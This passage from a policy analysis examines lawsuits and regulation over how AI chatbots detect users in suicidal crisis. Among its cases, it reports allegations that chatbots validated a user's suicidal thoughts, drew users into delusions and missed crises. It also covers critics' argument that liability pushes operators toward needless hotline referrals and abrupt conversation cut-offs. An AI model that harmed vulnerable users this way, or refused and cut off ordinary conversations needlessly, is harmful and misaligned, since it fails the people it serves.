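The most important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

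Garcia never went to trial. Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google, which had also been sued, settled with several families in January 2026 without admitting liability in their filings.

The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of negligence and of selling a defective product. It alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If so, a sensitivity target would have counted those flags as successes, and the dispute would be about what a reasonable operator does after a flag.

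OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer to the lawsuit that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both arguments are relevant to causation, and the referrals are also relevant to whether OpenAI breached its duty of care.

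Other cases come closer to a simple missed crisis. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines wrote "I need you to help me" to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and received no hotline number. He later survived a suicide attempt. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet could write the same words, so a detector that flagged them alone would flag a huge number of ordinary users. But the complaint describes a much longer exchange, in which Lines seemed to believe he was talking to God. A court might therefore have to decide whether a reasonable operator's detector would read whole conversations.

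National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. That ruling concerned the suit's overlap with a state court case, not whether OpenAI had been careless, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

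Joel Gavalas also sued Google, in March 2026, over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into escalating delusions that ended in his suicide (O'Brien, 2026). Google said publicly that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to crisis hotlines several times, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). In November another family sued Google over a 13-year-old girl whose parents and school allegedly received no alert during her months of conversations with Gemini. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the girl's lawyers, lists a negligence claim and a claim under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, so the case may give courts an early chance to interpret that law.

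### Is a chatbot a product?

Many of these families also claim strict product liability, which doesn't require them to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and product liability law doesn't cover services. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, notes that courts have usually classified software as a service rather than a product.

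Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned the app's design rather than ideas expressed in it. A missing or badly set crisis detector looks more like a design flaw than an idea. By contrast, a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge in *Social Media Cases* (2023) rejected product liability claims against social media companies but allowed negligence claims to continue.

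Whether the case is decided under negligence or product liability law could determine who has to justify the threshold. In a negligence case, the family must show that a reasonable operator would have chosen a different threshold. Under one of California's tests for a defective product, once the family shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An operator would then lose if it didn't produce its own figures for missed crises and false alarms.

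### Judging a miss after a death

Jurors know that the user died, and this makes the death seem more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this by asking people to judge a city's decision not to pay for a flood precaution. Some participants judged it before any flood had happened, and about three-quarters of them thought the risk too small to justify the expense. Others learned that a flood had followed, and most of them called the same decision negligent. Asking participants to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

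Hindsight bias could be severe in chatbot cases. A vague remark about being tired of everything looks like a warning once the reader knows that a suicide attempt followed, even though thousands of other users wrote something similar and were fine. Lawyers can at least show jurors a set of similar conversations, anonymised, and ask them to pick out the ones that preceded an attempt. Hindsight matters less when users stated a plan outright, because people can recognise the crisis without knowing the outcome.

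Hindsight bias makes courts too likely to find that an operator breached its duty, but the difficulty of proving causation makes operators too likely to avoid liability. These errors are unlikely to cancel out.

Court rulings are also slow. Garcia's case lasted about 15 months and ended without a decision on reasonable care. The coordinated cases in San Francisco arose from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. Operators would learn from a 2027 verdict what was careless in 2025. A principle such as "read the whole conversation" would still apply to newer models, but the verdict would not give operators a current sensitivity figure.

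Courts may also disagree. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate courts in October 2026, in complaints that share long identical passages. OpenAI could win in Idaho and lose in Iowa over the same software. Putting 33 cases before one judge reduces that risk within California. Disagreement can have some value, though, because a legislature that picks the wrong number makes the same mistake everywhere its law applies.

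### Would liability make chatbots worse?

Some critics think that suing operators will hurt the people it is meant to protect. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, predict that companies afraid of lawsuits will send users who never mentioned suicide to the 988 crisis line, or cut conversations off. They argue that either response can deepen shame and stop people from opening up. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. The survey relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, but it is a reason to take the harm from refusals seriously.

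The earlier rule for choosing a threshold, which weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss, shows why the worry is reasonable. Families sue over misses, but hardly anyone sues over a needless hotline message. If the operator counts only its own legal costs, a false alarm costs it nothing, so under that rule it should flag everyone, and only the risk of annoying customers discourages it from doing so.

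Some plaintiffs argue that chatbots should interrupt conversations with users in crisis. Focal News reports that the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, faults ChatGPT for not ending the conversation or alerting emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. If a jury agrees, other operators will have a strong reason to end such conversations early.

Under negligence, an operator that took reasonable care isn't liable for a miss. Miers and Yeh's claim that liability attaches to any conversation later linked to harm therefore describes strict liability better than negligence. The burden in Hand's formula also includes the harm that blanket messages do to other users. Their objection is stronger against fixed penalties. In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, Omary and Huddleston (2026) make a similar argument about the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress with penalties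 of $100,000 per violation. A company can't reduce those penalties by showing that its threshold was sensible.

Hotline messages haven't kept companies out of court either. OpenAI points to more than 100 referrals in *Raine*, and Google to several in *Gavalas*, but both still face wrongful death claims because the families object to other things the chatbots said. A lawyer who studied these cases would not advise an operator to rely on hotline numbers. Ending the conversation is a safer legal strategy, though a user who was harmed after an abrupt cut-off could sue over that too.

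Companies' actions since the first lawsuits offer support to both sides of the debate over liability. OpenAI announced parental controls and distress alerts soon after the Raines sued, the kind of improvement liability is supposed to produce. Character.AI, facing several suits, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. The families can see that as the removal of a dangerous product, though critics of liability can argue that lonely teenagers lost a source of support. Both companies were also under pressure from legislators and the press, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause of these changes.

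Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider a liability shield modelled on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* develops the comparison. Before Section 230, a court in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* held an online service responsible for users' posts partly because it moderated them, which made it legally safer not to moderate. An operator that looks for crises could face the same problem, because it learns about dangers that a less careful company never sees.

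But a shield that applied regardless of how well the detector worked would also remove a reason to improve it. Omary and Huddleston would pair the shield with incentives for providers that invest in better detection. Someone would then have to define "better", and the obvious way is to measure error rates.

### How operators can avoid the duty

The simplest way for an industry to keep the standard of care low is for no company to do much better than the others. If every detector catches about 70% of crises, a family that sues can't point to a rival product as proof that 90% was possible. Companies don't need to agree on this as long as they keep their results private.

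Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. A private arbitrator decides the case, usually in confidence, and the decision doesn't bind anyone else. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. She said the terms capped the company's liability at $100. Character.AI denied having claimed such a cap. Minors can often withdraw from contracts, and relatives who never accepted the terms may not be bound by them, but a family may have to spend months disputing whether the case belongs in court.

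Settlements have a similar effect. The January 2026 agreements removed the first cases that might have established what reasonable crisis detection requires, though they may have been the best outcome for the families, who avoided years of litigation and the risk of losing. Evidence can also stay hidden. Megan Garcia (2025) told the same Senate hearing that Character.AI had refused to let her see her son's final messages, claiming they were trade secrets.

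The most damaging tactic is to avoid measuring, which a company might do because plaintiffs use what it knew against it. In a case over the death of Zane Shamblin, the family argues that OpenAI breached its duty partly by accumulating extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT went on validating them, according to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Google remained a defendant in *Garcia* partly because the plaintiff had adequately alleged that it had actual knowledge of the product's dangers, according to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia.

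Suppose two operators each miss 20% of crises. The first pays clinicians to read a random sample of conversations, discovers the problem and spends six months fixing it. The second never checks how many crises it misses. If users of both services are harmed during those six months, the first operator's audit will be the main evidence against it, while the second can say it had no reason to suspect a problem. The makers of Ash took this risk when they published an audit that found 80 crises their classifier had missed.

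An operator that deliberately avoids measuring its missed crises can still be held liable, because courts also ask what a defendant should have known, and a jury may conclude that any reasonable operator would have checked. A company that did measure can also use the results in its favour, by showing that it weighed missed crises against false alarms when it chose its threshold. But if few operators run such checks, one that doesn't can cite industry custom as an excuse, and its lawyers can tell it so in advance. A law requiring every operator to sample its unflagged conversations would remove that excuse.

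## What do required procedures, audits and reports achieve?

A law that made every operator sample its unflagged conversations for missed crises would be a process requirement, because it wouldn't limit how many crises operators could miss. The state chatbot laws mostly impose lighter process requirements, such as keeping a protocol, publishing it and counting referrals.

### Regulating the planning

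*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when governments should use rules of this kind. It divides a company's work into planning, acting and output. A numeric target applies to the output, and a rule that prescribes a technology applies to the acting. Management-based regulation applies to the planning. The company must analyse its own risks, write procedures to control them and, often, keep records showing that it followed those procedures.

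Under a food safety system called HACCP, an American meat plant must identify the points in production where it can prevent contamination. It sets its own limit for each point, monitors that point and decides in advance what to do if a reading exceeds the limit. An equivalent for chatbots might be to list the ways a detector can miss a crisis, such as overlooking coded language or a vague remark late in a long conversation, and to check regularly for each.

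Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach suits problems where the government can't enforce a target because results are hard to measure, and where no single method suits every company because companies differ or their technology changes quickly. In those circumstances, companies know far more than the regulator about what can go wrong in their own operations.

Crisis detection clearly meets the condition that regulated firms differ, because a therapy app and a general assistant have very different users and operators replace their models often. It only partly meets the condition that results are hard to measure. Meat can reach the shops before the laboratory results arrive, and chemical explosions are too rare to count, but chat logs preserve the evidence, and the largest companies could afford to have clinicians read enough of it. The theory therefore makes a better case for relying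 on process requirements at a start-up than at the largest companies.

Operators also know less than the theory assumes. An operator that has never sampled its unflagged conversations has little idea how many crises it misses. A legal duty to analyse risks could change that. Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies often don't look for improvements because they don't expect the search to be worthwhile, and that companies required to analyse their risks can find changes worth making anyway. California's SB 243 requires a protocol but no analysis of how detection fails. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment, but only for chatbots that children use.

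### Protocols and clinicians

A written protocol shows a regulator what the operator intends to do, for instance whether it will respond to passive suicidal thoughts. It can't show how many users with such thoughts the software recognises, and a reader needs expertise to notice what the protocol leaves out. When the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 of them. At 42, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices thought that reviewing all the plans would take up to five more years.

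California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will receive the protocols, would need staff who understand both suicide and machine learning. SB 243 doesn't give the office power to inspect an operator or reject a protocol.

Companies also have a reason to leave out hazards that an inspector is unlikely to spot, especially hazards that are expensive to fix. For example, an operator that knows its detector misses teenage slang has little to gain from recording it.

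Publishing the protocol lets outsiders check whether the chatbot does what the operator promised, as the testers of ChatGPT's parental alerts tried to do. They can't check how it performs with real users, because they don't have the conversations. Operators may also write vaguer protocols if they have to publish them, since a family's lawyer can quote any promise the operator failed to keep. By contrast, Massachusetts requires companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but it keeps the plans confidential and doesn't require companies to carry them out.

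Massachusetts requires a state-authorised planner to certify each plan. A chatbot law could similarly require a licensed clinician to approve the crisis protocol, but lawmakers have rarely proposed anything like it. In *Governing AI in Mental Health*, Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues reviewed 143 state bills from 2022 to May 2025 that could affect the use of AI in mental health. Eighty included some kind of monitoring, but only six explicitly required oversight by licensed mental health professionals.

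A regulator can tell from a clinician's signature that a qualified person has read the protocol, but not whether the operator followed that person's advice. A clinician would learn much more from reading a sample of conversations every month than from approving a document once a year.

### What the referral count can't separate

The count of referral notices that SB 243 requires depends on more than the operator's threshold. If each flagged user receives one notice, the count is:

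Notices = people in crisis × sensitivity + everyone else × false-alarm rate

The table applies this to the example service from earlier sections, which has a million weekly users, 1,500 of them in crisis, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Each later row makes a different change to the first row.

| What changed | People in crisis | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Notices reported |
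|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Twice as many users are in crisis | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 9,970 | 12,670 |
| The operator lowers the threshold | 1,500 | 1,362 | 138 | 11,308 | 12,670 |
| The detector gets worse | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 11,470 | 12,670 |
| The service gains 12% more users | 1,677 | 1,509 | 168 | 11,161 | 12,670 |

All four changes raise the count by 12%, but they call for different responses. The state may need more hotline staff if twice as many users are in crisis, while the operator needs to repair the detector if it has got worse. The count is also a poor measure of distress. It rises by only 12% when the number of people in crisis doubles, because 88% of the original notices went to people who weren't in crisis.

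If the operator also reported its number of users, the office could recognise the growth in the last row. To tell the other three rows apart, clinicians would have to read conversations. About 21% of a sample of flagged conversations would be real crises if the number of people in crisis had doubled, compared with 11% after the change of threshold and 9% with the worse detector. The last two figures are too close to tell apart with a small sample. Clinicians would also have to read unflagged conversations to discover that one detector misses 138 people and the other 300.

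The official report can't contain any of this, because the California Legislature said the report "shall include only" the count and the protocols. The same sentence bars personal information, so the purpose may have been to protect privacy, but a total number of users or an error rate wouldn't identify anyone. An operator that wanted to disclose those figures would have to do so elsewhere.

Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta's software might have become better at finding it or started removing innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the increase was wrongful. Davy couldn't determine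 how much, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal and Meta doesn't publish its own estimate of precision. Complaints would probably reveal even fewer of the errors in crisis detection, since a person wrongly shown a hotline number has less reason to complain.

### Incident reports

An incident report describes a single failure in detail. Shumate and colleagues found that 29 of the 143 bills would have set up a system for reporting harmful events or near misses. Such reports can reveal failures that statistics would not, such as the private code of shapes and colours that the classifier missed in the Ash audit. If several companies reported similar cases, a regulator could warn the others.

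A regulator can't tell from these reports how common failures are, because an operator usually hears about a missed crisis only if someone complains or sues. An operator that looks for its mistakes will also report more of them than one that doesn't, so the operator that reports the most incidents may be the most careful.

The reports need common definitions too. Meat inspectors recorded repeated violations inconsistently, partly because their department had no uniform criteria for what counted as a repeat. The reports also depend on companies being willing to record their failures. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that, without protection for whistleblowers, companies had little reason not to falsify their records.

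### Audits and New York's hiring law

An independent auditor can check records that a regulator would otherwise have to trust. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations, and regards the audits required by the European Union's Digital Services Act as one of the law's most significant innovations. But the company being audited often chooses and pays the auditor. Coglianese and Lazer expect such auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. An audit also covers only what the law requires the auditor to examine.

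Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias and post the results online. The law doesn't require the tool to pass the audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

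The researchers couldn't conclude that the others were breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule human judgement, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. A missing audit could mean that the employer had no such tool, believed its tool was exempt, or had seen the results and kept them private. The paper calls this "null compliance". Employers with bad results had good reason to withhold them, because the figures could support a discrimination claim. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the rule of thumb in American employment law. (The ratio compares the share of one group that the tool selects with the share of the most selected group.)

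Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every published audit and found 116. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. *Auditing the Audits* also shows that the tools could often fall below the 0.8 guideline once applicants of unknown race or sex are counted. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, the true ratio would be 0.67. An audit of crisis detection could have the same weakness if it excluded ambiguous conversations.

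Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 at the same companies.

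California could also see null compliance, because it is disputed whether SB 243 covers general assistants. If the operator of one files no report in 2027, the public won't know whether it broke the law or was exempt. Researchers won't have to search hundreds of websites, as they did in New York, because one California office will post every operator's data. But the full audits under Adam's Law will be confidential, so nobody outside government will be able to examine them as Gerchick and colleagues examined New York's audits.

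### Do process rules change results?

After meat and poultry plants adopted HACCP, the share of samples containing *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

Evidence from the chemical industry is harder to interpret. Damage claims fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the main federal safety rule dates only from 1992. Massachusetts reported that companies' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% in the decade after it began requiring plans, and that toxic emissions fell by 87%. But emissions also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states that had no comparable law.

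A better test compares factories under different laws. *Are management-based regulations effective?* used data on just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants from a period when 14 states introduced planning rules for toxic chemicals, and found that the rules measurably improved plants' environmental performance. However, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge the benefits of such strategies too small or unreliable for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

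Researchers could evaluate these rules only because the Department of Agriculture tested meat for *Salmonella* and factories reported their toxic releases to a national inventory. No state chatbot law requires a comparable measurement of missed crises. SB 243's annual reports would look much the same whether the law worked as well as the food rules or did nothing.

The main worry about process rules is that companies will adopt the paperwork and change little else. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec called this "cosmetic compliance", arguing in 2003 that companies' internal compliance programmes often reduce their liability without preventing misconduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which judges increasingly accepted as evidence of fair treatment without asking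 whether they worked. A judge in a chatbot case could make the same mistake by treating a published crisis protocol as proof of reasonable care.

Weak inspection makes this easier. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. A regulator that reads chatbot protocols without seeing any conversations is likewise always limited to paperwork.

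### Publishing error rates without a limit

A law can require companies to disclose their error rates without setting a maximum. For example, Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their content moderation software is. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language.

The early figures were hard to compare. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine?* reports that TikTok defined its error rate as the share of removed videos and ads it restored after appeal, while X gave the share of all suspensions it overturned. Neither figure includes harmful posts the software missed. Davy calls the information published under this provision "essentially meaningless".

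The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template to make reports comparable. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight of them. The table shows the figures that six of these platforms gave for their moderation software. The last column is calculated from the other three.

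| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

YouTube reported that its software was 98.9% accurate but caught only 0.15% of the content that broke its rules. Software that never removed anything would also have been 98.9% accurate, which is the problem with overall accuracy described earlier.

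The last column uses the fact that every error is either a miss or a false alarm, so the three published figures determine how common violations were among the tested items:

Share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If the platforms used the usual definitions, about 1% of the items YouTube tested broke the rules, compared with 96% of TikTok's. TikTok may have tested mostly posts that its software had already flagged, in which case its high recall is little evidence of how much the software misses. Under the same definitions, Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. They may be averages across several systems. Ranking the platforms by any of these columns would be a mistake.

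Platforms also filled in the template differently. Only four gave figures by language. X covered seven of the 24 official languages, three platforms broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million removals and other actions that it took on its own initiative for violations of its terms of service, but a public database that should record the same actions contained only 0.15 million. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the template standardised the format of the reports but did not make platforms agree on what the template's terms meant.

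Disclosure was still useful, because YouTube would probably not have published a recall of 0.15% without the law, and regulators can now ask the company to explain the figure. A chatbot law modelled on Article 15 would reveal more than SB 243's count of notices, as long as it also specified which conversations operators must test and who decides whether each contains a crisis.

### Proposals for common tests

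Several researchers want outsiders to do more of the testing. In comments to the US Food and Drug Administration published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025), scholars from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon proposed four measures relevant to detection.

Some scholars want clinicians and people with experience of mental illness to help design standard tests of how chatbots behave in mental health conversations. The tests should draw on real, multi-turn conversations with users of different backgrounds and illnesses. This would make them more realistic than tests with simulated patients, but developers would need better ways to protect users' privacy. The scholars also warn that a good score can't prove that a chatbot improves anyone's health.

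Evaluators would also get access to the public version of the chatbot. Researchers usually test a model through a programming interface, which may lack the memory, personas and other settings of the consumer product. Companies often don't explain the differences. A regulator that tested only through this interface could approve a system that ordinary users never talk to.

Their third proposal is to make companies report how they evaluate their products, including which classifiers they use, how they consult clinicians, and when they refer users to hotlines. They call SB 243 a step in the right direction but want its reports to be more standardised and available to academic researchers. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a one-page list of recommendations, also calls for reports on performance and safety protocols, and for external auditors to have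 access to the models.

Finally, they propose that a trusted outside body run the tests, perhaps modelled on the face recognition programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers submit their software to NIST, which measures its accuracy and checks for demographic bias. With such a body, chatbot operators could no longer choose their own test cases, and the public could compare products on the same tests.

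Face recognition is easier to test than crisis detection, though, because there is a right answer to whether two photographs show the same person, while clinicians can disagree about whether a message expresses suicidal thoughts. Companies also update chatbots so often that a test result could be out of date within weeks.

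## Can the three kinds of rule be combined?

A US rule for rapid flu tests already combines numeric targets with required procedures. These tests look for viral proteins in a patient's sample, and many older ones missed too many infections. In an order (Federal Register, 2017), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved them from medical device class I to class II, whose devices must meet "special controls" written for their type.

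The controls require a rapid test to catch at least 90% of influenza A infections and correctly clear at least 95% of uninfected samples, compared with a laboratory culture of the virus. Manufacturers can instead compare their product with a molecular test, which detects the virus's genetic material. Molecular tests are very sensitive, and the rapid test has to catch only 80% of the infections they find. The required figure therefore depends on the reference standard, as it would for crisis detection.

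Flu tests must still meet these minimums, according to the CDC's *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza*. The FDA still uses special controls for new products, and in 2026 it codified a set for simple point-of-care COVID tests.

The agency can't simply do the same for ChatGPT, because it regulates software as a medical device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting that covered generative AI devices for mental health but not general chatbots. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Legislators could still use the agency's methods, and they could combine the three kinds of rule in at least five ways.

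### Publishing error rates without a pass mark

A law could require every operator to measure and publish its sensitivity and false-alarm rate each year, with penalties for failing to report but none for a bad result. The flu rule has a similar requirement alongside its minimums. Each year the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) choose current strains of the virus. Manufacturers test their products on these strains using a standard protocol and must publish their results for the last three years by 31 July. A product doesn't have to detect any particular number of strains, but its label must warn about those it misses.

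The way people talk about suicide changes, much as flu viruses mutate. Each year, a health agency could send operators new slang and coded expressions, with instructions for testing them. The testing would also need real conversations. The FDA warns against reading too much into the yearly flu results, because they don't directly show how a test performs on patients' samples.

The statute would have to define a crisis, require operators to sample unflagged conversations and specify who labels them. Otherwise the figures would be as hard to compare as those that social media platforms publish in Europe. Then an operator would have to find out how many crises it misses, and a family could use the published figures in a negligence case. But an operator that nobody sues could report 60% sensitivity every year without breaking the law.

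### A pass mark on a hidden test

Under this design, a regulator would run a secret set of simulated conversations through every chatbot. Each one would have to catch a minimum share of the crises and stay below a maximum rate of false alarms.

The flu rule sets both limits but relies on studies that manufacturers run themselves. The federal rule on automatic emergency braking is another precedent. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, wrote test procedures for false activation as well as for detecting pedestrians. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the Department of Transportation was preparing amendments in March 2026. The braking tests are public, so a chatbot law would have to add a requirement to keep its tests secret.

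VERA-MH and DistressBench are candidates for the test, but neither is ready for legal use. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* warns against using VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification, and Stanford HAI said in December 2025 that no benchmark was complex enough to certify a chatbot as a therapist. Saying that a chatbot met a pass mark for detection would be a much smaller claim than certifying it as a therapist, and a good test could support that claim sooner.

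Passing would still not guarantee good performance in use. The FDA acknowledged that some flu tests did much worse in published field studies than in the studies their manufacturers submitted. One commenter warned that a manufacturer could compare its product with both culture and a molecular test, then submit the results even if it had passed only one comparison. The FDA kept both options because culture is reliable when laboratories perform it correctly. A chatbot law could avoid this problem by allowing only one reference standard and requiring operators to report every attempt.

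### A safe harbour

A safe harbour would connect the numeric target to negligence law. A court would presume that an operator who met the target had taken reasonable care, unless an injured user rebutted that presumption. Operators could ignore the target without penalty, but they would lose the presumption.

California considered a presumption of this kind and dropped it. The May 2025 version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer exercised reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its AI, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that the governor signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not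 conclusive of" the case. Late amendments removed state minimum safety standards from the bill, a change welcomed by BSA, a software trade group. The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers.

Other states have also moved cautiously. Colorado's original AI Act imposed a duty of reasonable care and presumed that companies following its procedures had met it. The state repealed that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and the replacement has no duty of care (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law starts in January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Virginia has only ordered a study of verification bodies, according to an April announcement by Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes them.

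The most detailed proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*. As introduced, it would let the attorney general license private verifiers. Each applicant would propose an acceptable level of risk, along with "measurable outcome metrics", targets and data sources. An applicant could therefore propose 95% sensitivity for crisis detection, and the attorney general would decide whether that was adequate.

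An operator with a verified chatbot would be presumed not liable for injuries arising from the verified risk. To rebut that presumption, the injured person would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the operator caused the injury through conduct on a specified list. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding known weaknesses and failing to make required corrections. It doesn't include ordinary carelessness, so an operator that negligently chose a bad threshold could keep its protection.

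Ohio's bill would also require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence, perhaps after a chance to fix the problem, if a verified product causes the kind of harm the verifier was meant to prevent. A detector with 95% sensitivity misses one crisis in 20. If the attorney general treated a death after a missed crisis as harm caused by the chatbot, few verifiers would risk certifying a service with millions of users.

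A narrower presumption would cover only the accuracy of detection. Meeting a detection target shouldn't protect a company from claims about how its chatbot responds. The dispute in *Raine*, for instance, is mostly about ChatGPT's replies.

### Separate figures for each response

A law could set different requirements for showing a hotline message and for calling a parent, because a needless message does far less harm than a needless call. The FDA's advisers supported tiered requirements in principle but did not propose figures. They asked for a framework graded by risk and for trials that report false-negative rates for safety events. They also wanted much stronger evidence for a device that treats undiagnosed people without a clinician than for one that a doctor prescribes.

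For example, a law could require hotline messages in at least 95% of crises and no more than 2% of other conversations. For alerts to parents or chosen contacts, it could drop the minimum sensitivity and require at least half the alerts to be correct after human review. The school alerts in Lawrence, Kansas, would have failed that requirement, since officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them. Even good detectors can't predict who is about to attempt suicide, so the law could require a trained person to decide whether to call emergency services and record the reasons.

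VERA-MH would suit the hotline requirement better than it would suit the other rules. Its scoring guide rates a missed risk as having high potential for harm and a false positive as having low potential. That is reasonable for a hotline message, which a user can ignore, but wrong for an alert that reveals a teenager's private thoughts to a parent.

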